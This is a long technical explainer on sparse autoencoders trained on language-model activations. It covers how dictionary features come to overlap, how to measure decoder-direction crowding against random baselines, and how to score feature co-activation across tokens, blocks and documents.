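# Neighbour density and feature co-activation in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

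## Sparse autoencoders and how their features come to overlap

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can have millions of entries. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name. For example, researchers at Anthropic found one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But trained autoencoders also contain many entries that point in nearly the same direction, and many that respond to the same stretches of text. Both kinds of overlap are easy to measure, but researchers disagree about what they mean. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to explain a single entry or switch it off.

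### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector for each token, called the activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its entries are hard to interpret because, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a single entry may respond to many different things.

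The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, which are the basis of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations. The activation at a token is then roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network also represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles.

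This packing causes interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept present on the same input. If most concepts are absent most of the time, the interference is rare and small enough for a network to suppress. So some overlap exists in the network before anyone trains an autoencoder on it. Features in crowded dictionaries mostly overlap much more than directions that are almost at right angles, and the explanation lies in how the autoencoder learns.

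### The encoder and the decoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list f of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Training sets the matrix E, the offsets e and b, and the vectors d₁ to dₘ. The function σ sets most activations to zero. A feature consists of an activation fᵢ, which measures how strongly it fires on a given token, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and the number of features, m, is the dictionary's width.

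Each decoder direction has length one because many training schemes penalize large activations. Without a fixed length, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes unit length as the way to prevent this. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, and afterwards rescale the directions to length one. Fixed length also makes closeness simple to compute, because the cosine similarity of two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

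Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. The total number of features overstates how many are in use, since roughly 65% of those in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

A feature is also different from the concept it may stand for. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Many call the autoencoder's units "latents" and keep "feature" for what the network itself represents. Shi and colleagues do so, arguing that an autoencoder study has to establish that the two match. They also repeat a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, that many of its units probably overlap and that 30 million units would not correspond to 30 million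 separate features in the network.

### How training enforces sparsity

Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which does not by itself favour using few features. Designers encourage sparsity in one of four main ways.

The oldest is the L1 penalty, which adds λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) to the error, where the designer chooses the weight λ. It favours using few features because of the triangle inequality. The lengths of several vectors always sum to at least the length of their total, with equality only if they all point the same way. Leaving the offset b aside, an exact reconstruction of a vector of length 3 therefore needs a total activation of at least 3, and reaches that minimum only when every active feature points along the vector, as a single feature in that direction would. The penalty also pulls all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. For this reason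 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call L1 an imperfect stand-in for L0, the number of active features.

Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest, without a sparsity penalty. The incentive to use one feature for each piece of content now comes from the reconstruction error, because using two of the k features for one piece leaves one fewer for the rest of the token's content.

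TopK keeps k active features for every token, however simple or complicated the token is. Bussmann and colleagues propose BatchTopK, which lets the number vary by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. In their test, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Features still compete during training as they do under TopK, but across the whole batch, so when one token uses fewer features, others can use more. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this competition, so a token's active features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

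JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, setting activations below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active features (L0). Each active feature adds the same penalty however strongly it fires, which avoids the shrinking effect of L1. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so they use an approximate one during training.

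All four rules limit only the feature activations, BatchTopK across a whole batch and the other three on each token separately. None of them penalizes a dictionary for having two nearly parallel directions. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every model activation perfectly by placing a direction everywhere in the space, but it would have no structure.

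### A worked example: colour, red and blue

Let "colour", "red" and "blue" be three directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. Suppose the network's activation is colour + red whenever a token names something red, and colour + blue whenever it names something blue. This example ignores any other information the token might carry.

One dictionary contains the three directions unchanged. On a red token, only the colour and red features fire, each with activation 1. The reconstruction is exact, and the L1 penalty is 2.

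Another dictionary has two features instead of three, the merged directions (colour + red)/√2 and (colour + blue)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each a length of one. On a red token, only the merged red feature fires. Its activation is √2, so this dictionary also reconstructs colour + red exactly. The L1 penalty is √2, about 1.41, which is the lowest any exact code can have because it equals the length of colour + red.

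Now take the cosine between the merged directions:

(colour + red)·(colour + blue)/2 = (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/2 = 0.5

The three original directions were orthogonal, but the pressure towards sparsity has produced merged directions that have cosine 0.5 with one another. That is very close in a space of 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. Adding more colours makes the neighbourhood denser, since each new merged direction has cosine 0.5 with all the existing ones.

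Under L1, training can reach the merged solution gradually. Suppose the dictionary keeps its colour feature but shifts its red feature to point along red + ½ colour. On a red token, the colour feature then fires at 0.5 and the red one at √1.25, for a total of about 1.62, compared with 2 when the features were separate. Each further shift lowers the total again. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves the general result for any activation strengths. Under TopK, the half-way position has no such advantage, because the colour feature still takes up a place until the merge is complete.

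Merging sometimes requires more features. Merging red with colour adds none, because anything red is also coloured. But colour and shape are independent, so ten colours and ten shapes need twenty features if the dictionary represents them separately and a hundred if it has one for every pairing, such as "red triangle". A narrow dictionary has room for few pairings, which is one reason to expect more merging as dictionaries widen.

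It is harder to say whether the merged dictionary is wrong. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested a case close to the colour example. Each input combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes", and the autoencoders, trained with an L1 penalty, mostly learned directions for the combinations. Changing the learning rate or the weight of the penalty did not fix this. Even when three quarters of the inputs contained a single property, the autoencoders recovered the separate properties only some of the time. Readers of the post objected that the combinations were the main directions of variation in the data, and that nothing in the data identified the intended directions as the true ones. Evan Anders accepted this for the first of the two datasets. The same objection applies to red and blue above. If colour never occurs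 without a particular hue, the activations alone cannot show that "colour" is a separate feature. We would need to know whether later layers of the network use it by itself.

### Names for kinds of overlap

Two features are near-duplicates if their decoder directions are almost the same, whether or not they fire together. Merged red and merged blue, whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, are neighbours but not near-duplicates.

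Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features replace one general feature, usually in a wider dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. The merged colours are the same kind of split.

In feature absorption, the general feature remains in the dictionary but does not fire in some cases where a more specific feature carries its content. The standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (2024), is a feature for words that start with S that does not fire on "short". In the colour example, the dictionary would keep a colour feature that fires on other hues, but the merged red feature would fire instead on red tokens. The directions of these two features have a cosine of 1/√2, about 0.71.

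In feature sharding, several features write nearly the same direction but fire in separate contexts. Jin and colleagues describe this pattern without using the term. They attribute it to autoencoders having no rule that makes them use the same feature for the same concept from one token to the next.

"Density" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Neighbour density is the mean cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its k nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) computes it with k = 10 and calls it neighbour crowding. Firing frequency, which many papers call "feature density", is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures it this way, and Gao and colleagues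 describe features as dense when they fire on a large share of tokens. A feature can be high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a merged feature for mauve might fire on a few tokens in a million and still have ten neighbours at cosine 0.5, while the unmerged colour feature fires on every colour word and has no close neighbour.

Features that are close together do not necessarily fire together. If a token never names two colours at once, merged red and merged blue never fire on the same token, even though their cosine is 0.5. In the unmerged dictionary, red fires only when colour does, yet their cosine is 0. Co-activation, the degree to which two features are active on the same tokens, therefore has to be measured separately from cosine similarity.

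Researchers also intervene on features. Steering pushes the network towards what a feature stands for, most simply by adding a multiple of dᵢ to the activation while the network runs. Hussein and colleagues describe a variant that raises or lowers fᵢ, decodes, and replaces the original activation with the reconstruction, which also adds the autoencoder's errors to the network. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of image-fitting networks, does this in the simplest way, by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and observing what changes in the output. On a red token, ablating merged red removes colour as well as red.

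### Three readings of a crowded neighbourhood

Some researchers regard crowding as a training defect, in which the pressure for sparsity produces several features where one would have been enough. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats cosine similarity between decoder directions as a direct measure of redundancy. Others regard crowding as finer resolution, in which nearby directions represent related but distinct concepts that a narrower dictionary had combined. A third view builds on *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that some concepts take up several dimensions at once, as when the days of the week lie on a circle. On this view, each feature in a crowded group covers one part of such a shape.

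## Measuring how crowded the decoder directions are

All three readings start from the cosines between decoder directions, which anyone can compute from a released autoencoder without running the language model. Researchers summarize these cosines in several ways, and a feature can look crowded by one summary and isolated by another. The summaries also mean little without a comparison to a random dictionary of the same size.

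### From the decoder matrix to a measure

An analyst first removes the features that never fire and rescales the remaining directions to length one. The dot products of all pairs then form an m × m table of cosines, where m is the number of remaining features. The table has about 268 million entries for 16,384 features and 4.3 billion for 65,536, so the analyst has to compute it in blocks for a wide dictionary. For each feature, the analyst then sorts its cosines with the other features from largest to smallest.

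The first entry in the sorted row is the feature's maximum cosine:

MC(i) = max dᵢ·dⱼ, over all j ≠ i

The mean of the first k entries is its neighbour density, where n₁ to nₖ are the k nearest neighbours:

ND(i) = (dᵢ·dₙ₁ + dᵢ·dₙ₂ + … + dᵢ·dₙₖ) / k

The number of neighbours, k, is unrelated to the k in TopK. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether crowding predicts how hard a feature is to steer. It averages over 50 neighbours, while Lim and colleagues use 10.

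Another option is to count the neighbours above a threshold τ:

C(i) = the number of j ≠ i with dᵢ·dⱼ > τ

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* sets τ at 0.7 and checks its results at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

Two invented features show how much the choice matters. The first has one near-duplicate, at cosine 0.95. The second is merged red from the colour example, in a dictionary where it has cosine 0.5 with each of ten other merged colours. Both features have cosine 0.06 with all their remaining neighbours.

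| Feature | Maximum cosine | Density, k = 10 | Density, k = 50 | Neighbours above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One near-duplicate | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Merged red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

Maximum cosine detects the near-duplicate but does not show whether a feature has one close neighbour or fifty. Density picks out the group of colours, but averaging almost hides the near-duplicate. A larger k also lowers the density of features in any group with fewer than k members, which is why merged red falls from 0.50 to 0.15.

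For their widest Gemma dictionary, Khan and colleagues also measure how similarity falls off with distance. They use the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, unrelated to the threshold above) between a feature's cosines to its nearest neighbours and the neighbours' rank order. If the neighbours are ranked by closeness, the correlation is perfect for every feature and cannot be used to distinguish features, so anyone repeating the study would need a fuller definition.

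A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In the colour example, the absorbed pair, colour and merged red, is just above the threshold at 0.71. Merged red and merged blue are below it at 0.5, however many colours the dictionary splits. The number of neighbours above 0.7 is therefore a poor measure of this kind of splitting.

It also matters whether a study counts features or pairs, since a group of n mutually close features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The largest total in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 1.34 million pairs above 0.7, comes from autoencoders with about 65,000 features, trained on a small model of children's stories. Nearly all of these pairs fell within the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, yet only 28.6% of the features in that quarter belonged to such a pair. Large groups of mutually close features produce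 this pattern, and the pair count alone would suggest that crowding was much more widespread.

### Clustering the directions

Clustering identifies whole groups of features. HDBSCAN, a common clustering algorithm, uses distances, so the analyst converts each cosine c to 1 − c. For each feature, HDBSCAN finds the distance to a neighbour of fixed rank, such as the fifth. This distance is small where directions are dense. If two features are closer together than the larger of their two neighbour distances, HDBSCAN uses that larger value as the distance between them, which spreads out the sparse regions. It then links features in order of distance, keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances, and leaves the other features unassigned, as noise.

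Some of the resulting groups are easy to interpret, such as a set of features for the points of the compass. But HDBSCAN can leave the large majority of a language model's dictionary unassigned, and the share varies with the settings. An unassigned feature may still have one near-duplicate, since a pair is too small to count as a group.

Members of a cluster may also be far apart. For example, if four directions lie in a plane, each 30 degrees from the next, adjacent ones have cosine similarity 0.87. An algorithm that links neighbours can therefore put all four in one cluster, although the first and last are at right angles. This is useful when searching for concepts that curve through several dimensions, but misleading when looking for copies of one direction.

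None of these measures detects a direction that is a combination of several others. The normalized sum of ten orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them, even though the dictionary could reproduce it exactly from those ten. The measures also miss opposite directions, whose cosine is −1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work that found such pairs among frequently firing features in Gemma Scope.

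### What chance alone would give

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so for a random vector each averages 1/d. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is distributed like a single coordinate of such a vector, so it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, or 0.021. Each of 16,384 random features has 16,383 possible neighbours. The largest of that many draws from a normal distribution lies about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum cosine is about 0.083. The 50 nearest neighbours are the top 0.3% of the draws and average about 3.05 standard deviations above the mean, so the density is about 0.063.

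The table lists such baselines next to the averages Khan and colleagues report at layer 20. The larger model, Gemma 2 9B, has 3,584 dimensions.

| Dictionary | Maximum cosine: random | Maximum cosine: reported | Density, k = 50: random | Density, k = 50: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 features | 0.08 | 0.392 | 0.06 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features | 0.09 | 0.547 | 0.07 | 0.323 |
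| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 features | 0.07 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0.212 |

The reported values are three to six times the random ones. They vary a good deal between features. In the first dictionary, maximum cosine has a standard deviation of 0.143, but a feature one standard deviation below the average would still have a maximum cosine of about 0.25, three times the chance level.

These averages cover 100 features from each 2B dictionary and 75 from the 9B one. Khan and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they fired on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text, kept the top 300, and then dropped those whose directions barely changed the model's output. Features connected with refusal may be more or less crowded than the rest of the dictionary, so the averages can't be used to estimate how crowded a typical Gemma Scope feature is.

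*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports nearest-neighbour cosines in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of the 2B model, without selecting features by topic. The cosines were again well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. In some of the dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a nearest neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Very close neighbours were more common in Inception-v1, an image classifier. Near-duplicates are therefore rare in these Gemma dictionaries, and most of the crowding comes from features that are less closely aligned.

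Uniformly random directions are a weak baseline, since a network's activations do not vary equally in every dimension. Random directions within a smaller subspace would have larger cosines, but no single subspace size fits both reported figures. The maximum cosine of 0.392 would require about 100 dimensions, and the density of 0.194 would require about 250. At least for the selected features, it is more accurate to say that each has a few unusually close neighbours than that the whole dictionary is evenly crowded.

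### Does the dictionary run out of room?

One might expect crowding simply because a dictionary holds far more directions than the space has dimensions. The Welch bound shows how much overlap this forces. For any m unit vectors in d dimensions, the squares of all m² cosines, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself, sum to at least m²/d. Removing the m self-comparisons and dividing by the m(m − 1) that remain gives a minimum for the average squared cosine. The largest cosine cannot be below the root of that average:

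max |dᵢ·dⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The bound is 0.019 for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions and 0.020 for 65,536 features. It never exceeds 1/√d, about 0.021, however many features the dictionary has.

The bound applies to the pair with the largest absolute cosine in the whole dictionary, and an actual arrangement may not reach it. A random dictionary of the smaller size is easy to construct, and the largest absolute cosine among its 134 million pairs would be about 0.12. Every pair in a dictionary of that size could therefore be much further apart than the average nearest neighbours in the table.

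Lack of space explains very little of why wider dictionaries look more crowded. Quadrupling the width of a random dictionary raises the expected maximum cosine by less than 0.01, while the reported average rose by 0.155. The two widths involve different selected features, which may account for some of the gap. Training places the new directions near existing ones, as one would expect if a wider dictionary has room for more merged pairings. Khan and colleagues instead attribute the higher values at 65,536 features to the construction of the wider dictionary, and suggest that the still larger dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model, compresses its directions into a more crowded space.

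### Comparing one dictionary with another

Raw densities depend on the number of dimensions, the width and the choice of k, even when the directions are random. Lim and colleagues train dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, a small research model with 512 dimensions. At k = 10, a random dictionary of that shape has a density of about 0.15, compared with about 0.07 for one the shape of the smaller Gemma 2 2B dictionary. A density of 0.15 would therefore suggest crowding in the Gemma dictionary but not in the Pythia-70m one.

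The sparsity rule changes the geometry too. Lim and colleagues found that cosines within a dictionary fell when they let TopK keep more features per token. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some such dependence. Even when each feature responds to exactly one source in the data, correlations between the sources tilt the learned directions slightly, and the tilt disappears only as the weight of the sparsity penalty approaches zero. For example, if categories never occur together and the network stores them at right angles, the learned directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles.

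Dictionaries trained on different models often also differ in width and activation rule. The Llama dictionary has 131,072 features and uses BatchTopK, whereas the Gemma ones are narrower and use JumpReLU. Khan and colleagues report higher densities for Llama, but the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

One remedy is to generate random directions with the same m and d, apply the same k, and report the excess over that control. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) similarly compares each of 40 released decoders, from five model families, with a random one. It uses a different statistic, leverage, which measures how far a direction stands out from those the rest of the dictionary covers. Average leverage is exactly d/m for any dictionary, trained or random, so it depends only on the dictionary's shape.

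Percentile ranks are simpler. The analyst sorts each dictionary's features by density and compares, for example, one dictionary's most crowded tenth with another dictionary's. Ranks are useful for studying how features within a dictionary differ, such as whether the crowded ones are easier to steer. They don't measure the overall amount of crowding, since even a random dictionary has a most crowded tenth.

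A randomly rotated dictionary cannot serve as a baseline for density, because rotation turns every direction together and leaves all the cosines within the dictionary unchanged. Rotation does destroy any correspondence with a second dictionary, so Lim and colleagues use it to check whether dense packing alone could make features from two training runs appear to match.

### Dead features and shared directions

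A dead feature never fires but still has a decoder direction, so it can appear as another feature's nearest neighbour. The share of dead features can vary widely within one study. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, 0.17% of features were dead when TopK kept 64 features per token, and 69.3% were dead when it kept 256. They score only features that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. As they describe it, this rule restricts which features receive a score but does not remove dead features from the neighbour lists of other features.

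Counting dead features can greatly change the number of close pairs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* divides features into four groups by their average share of a token's total activation and counts the close pairs within each group. Excluding the least active group's pairs that contain a dead feature removed 0.08% of the close pairs across all four groups for Gated autoencoders, but 51.7% for JumpReLU autoencoders.

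The paper suggests that dead features keep directions close to their random starting points, which then match by accident. But if the starting points are independent, a cosine of 0.7 in 512 dimensions is about 16 standard deviations from zero, so accidental matches would essentially never occur. Something else must have brought these directions together, perhaps training steps that moved many features in the same way before they stopped firing. The pairs have no effect on the reconstruction, so a study of overlap among working features should leave them out.

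A component shared by every direction also inflates density. If each decoder direction has cosine c with the same unit vector and is otherwise random, the expected cosine between any two directions is c². With c = 0.3, this adds 0.09 to the expected cosine of every pair, which is more than the chance value of the maximum cosine in Gemma. The analyst can check for this by subtracting the average decoder direction from each direction, rescaling the results to length one and computing the density again.

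*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that typical decoder directions were at 90 to 94 degrees to the mean activation, which is the obvious candidate for u because activations cluster around it. Even at 94 degrees, this shared component would add only about 0.005 to each cosine. The decoder's constant offset b can represent the mean, so the individual directions don't have to. The directions may still share some other component, so the check is worth making.

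### Very large activations

Delisle and Tan study a harder case. Some tokens, often the first in a text, produce enormous values in a few dimensions of the activation. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, this puts between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, v. An autoencoder can represent this part of the activation with one feature pointing along v, or with several features that point partly along v and whose other components cancel. TopK does not favour the single feature as long as both options fit within the limit of k active features.

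Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 of these partly aligned features in each model, about 1% of the live ones. They compared training runs and did not measure neighbour density, but the geometry suggests that density would be a poor guide here. For example, two features can each have a squared cosine of 0.1 with v while their other components are exactly opposite. Added in equal amounts, they point along v, yet their cosine with each other is −0.8. If 65 such features combine equally to point along v, the average cosine between them is about 0.09, close to what chance gives for a nearest neighbour, so they would not look crowded even though they jointly represent one direction.

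The number of these features also depends on the training rule. In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the number with a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3 from 65 to 1,307 per run, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Two autoencoders with nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction error can therefore have quite different geometry.

Leaving out the first token helps in some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but for Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Lim and colleagues kept the first position, where Pythia-70m's activation is about nine times the median length, so their dictionaries may contain features of this kind. For an existing dictionary, one option is to remove the component along v from every decoder direction, rescale, and recompute the cosines. Delisle and Tan make this correction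 when they compare features from separate runs.

### Decoder or encoder similarity

Each feature also has an encoder direction, which is a row of E. The dot product of that row with the activation, together with the feature's offset, determines how strongly the feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that redundancy should be defined by similar decoder directions, because the decoder determines what a feature adds and the encoder determines when.

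Its best argument is that the training objective favours merging features with duplicate encoders, but not features with duplicate decoders that fire on separate tokens. If two features have the same encoder direction and offset, they fire on the same tokens with the same activation f, and together they add f(dᵢ + dⱼ). A single feature pointing along dᵢ + dⱼ could add the same vector. Under TopK, merging the two lets another feature be active. Under L1, it lowers the penalty from 2f to f‖dᵢ + dⱼ‖, unless the two directions already coincide. The argument covers exact duplicates in an optimal autoencoder, and real autoencoders may keep near-duplicates of both encoders and decoders.

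The paper also argues that encoder directions reflect the need for sparsity more than meaning. An encoder direction close to the mean activation would make its feature fire on almost everything, so encoder directions have to be nearly at right angles to the mean. This argument is weaker, because the constraint fixes roughly one of the 2,304 dimensions and leaves the encoder free in the rest, and because the decoder directions in the same autoencoders are also nearly at right angles to the mean.

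The paper compares decoder cosines with the similarity of the explanations a language model wrote for the features, and finds a rank correlation of 0.42. Decoder similarity therefore carries some information about meaning, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The correlation also does not show that encoder similarity would do worse.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as a pair of directions, an encoder direction for reading and a decoder direction for writing. For each side, they count the features whose direction picks out a coherent set of words in the model's vocabulary. In the Gemma 2 models, where encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned, the two sides give similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such features on the decoder side is near zero in the early layers and passes 50% by the last, while the share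 on the encoder side starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. A study of early Llama layers that used only decoder directions would therefore miss most of what these features recognize.

Encoder similarity also helps sort crowded pairs, because a low encoder cosine in a crowded pair is a reason to suspect sharding. Among the pairs that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts as redundant, the average encoder cosine was 0.43 for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and 0.66 for the rest. In one pair from Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21.

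Whether a feature fires also depends on its offset and, under TopK, on the strength of its competitors, so close decoder directions don't prove that two features fire together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features whose decoder directions are exactly correct but which almost never fire, because competing features are usually stronger. To find out whether two features fire on the same tokens, researchers have to run text through the model and record the features' activations.

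## Measuring which features fire together, and reading the two measures jointly

Running text through the model gives every feature a list of activations, one per token, most of them zero. Co-activation measures compare two of these lists. Many formulas exist, and they can give very different results for the same pair of features, mainly because some features fire far more often than others.

### The table of firings

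Suppose that, out of 1,000,000 tokens, feature A fires on 10,000, feature B fires on 1,000, and both fire on 900. These counts fill a two-by-two table:

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| A does not fire | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the two features were unrelated, they would fire on the same token by chance about 10,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times. They actually fire together 90 times as often.

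Let a be the number of tokens on which feature A fires, b the number on which B fires, t the number on which both fire, and N the total number of tokens. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines the first five scores below. The last column gives the score of an unrelated pair with the same firing frequencies.

| Score | Formula | This pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
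| Jaccard similarity | t / (a + b − t) | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Dice score | 2t / (a + b) | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Simple matching | (N − a − b + 2t) / N | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Phi coefficient | (Nt − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)) | 0.28 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | t / min(a, b) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Containment of B in A | t / b | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Containment of A in B | t / a | 0.09 | 0.001 |

B almost never fires without A, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.09 because A fires ten times as often. Even if every firing of B coincided with one of A, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.10 and phi only 0.31. Both scores are symmetric, so unlike the two containments, they cannot distinguish a rare feature nested inside a common one from two equally common features that seldom coincide.

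The overlap coefficient always equals the larger containment. It detects the nesting here, but it would also be 0.90 for two equally common features that share 90% of their firings. An analyst needs both containments to tell a nested pair from a duplicated one. Simple matching is of little use for sparse features because nearly all of its value comes from tokens on which neither feature fires.

Containment also needs a baseline, because if A fired on 90% of all tokens, every unrelated feature would have a containment of about 0.90 in A. One correction subtracts A's firing frequency p from the containment r and rescales, giving (r − p)/(1 − p). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* applies this correction to synthetic data to test whether a feature fires only when one known concept is present. For the pair above, the corrected value is still 0.90 because p is only 0.01. The corrected value also equals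 phi divided by the largest phi that the two firing frequencies allow.

### Taking activation strength into account

The scores in the table treat a weak firing and a strong one alike. Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves, where f̄ is a feature's mean activation and s its standard deviation:

r(i, j) = mean of (fᵢ − f̄ᵢ)(fⱼ − f̄ⱼ) / (sᵢsⱼ)

Phi is the same quantity with every activation replaced by 1 or 0. The uncentred cosine leaves out the subtraction of the means:

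ρ(i, j) = mean of fᵢfⱼ / √(mean of fᵢ² × mean of fⱼ²)

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this second formula and calls it activation similarity. Because activations are never negative, the measure ranges from 0 for features that never fire together to 1 for features whose activations are always in the same proportion.

Activation similarity can change greatly with how strongly the features fire, even when the table of firings stays the same. Suppose B fires at strength 1 whenever it fires. If A fires at 10 on the 900 shared tokens and at 1 on its other tokens, activation similarity is 0.90. If A instead fires at 1 on the shared tokens and at 10 on the others, it is 0.03.

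The two formulas give nearly the same value for rare features, because the means are close to zero, but can differ widely for features that fire often. Two unrelated features that each fire at strength 1 on half of all tokens have a Pearson correlation of 0 but an activation similarity of 0.5. A high activation similarity between two frequent features may therefore mean only that both fire often.

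To get one number per feature rather than per pair, Khan and colleagues average the Pearson correlations between a feature and its most co-active partners. They test this average as a predictor of steering cost. Like neighbour density, the average can be low even when a feature has one close partner.

### Token, block or document

An analyst also has to decide what counts as firing together. Under the strictest definition, both features must fire on the same token. Li and colleagues use a looser definition and count two features as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens. They also ignore activations of 1 or less.

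Counts over blocks, the looser unit, measure whether two features share a topic, which they can do while having nothing else in common. Merged red and merged blue from the colour example never fire on the same token, but a passage about a painting may activate both. Suppose that a tenth of a corpus is computer code, and that two features fire only on code, each on 5% of code tokens and independently of the other. Counted by token, their phi is about 0.05. Counted in blocks of 256 tokens, it is almost exactly 1, because both features fire in practically every block of code and in no other block.

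Measuring co-activation over blocks also raises the overlap expected by chance. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues study has about 16,000 features, of which 41 fire on an average token, so a typical feature fires on 0.25% of tokens. If those firings were scattered at random, the feature would appear in 47% of blocks, and two unrelated features like this would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.31. Their phi would still be 0, because phi subtracts the overlap expected by chance. Real firings are clumped, so the true chance level is lower, but phi is still the safer score for blocks.

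Some autoencoders receive only one vector per document. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains autoencoders on embeddings that each represent the whole abstract of a scientific paper. Two features that fire on the same abstract both contribute to reconstructing the same vector, just as two features that fire on the same token do in a language model. The resulting co-activation counts are therefore more like token counts than block counts, even though the unit is a document.

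### Rare features

Many features fire so rarely that a sample of ordinary size gives little information about them. If two features each fire once in 10,000 tokens, each fires about 100 times in a million tokens, and chance alone would produce 0.01 joint firings. Unrelated features would therefore usually have no joint firings in such a sample, so a count of zero does not show that the two fire together less often than chance. A count of zero becomes informative only when chance would produce about three joint firings, which for this pair takes 300 million tokens.

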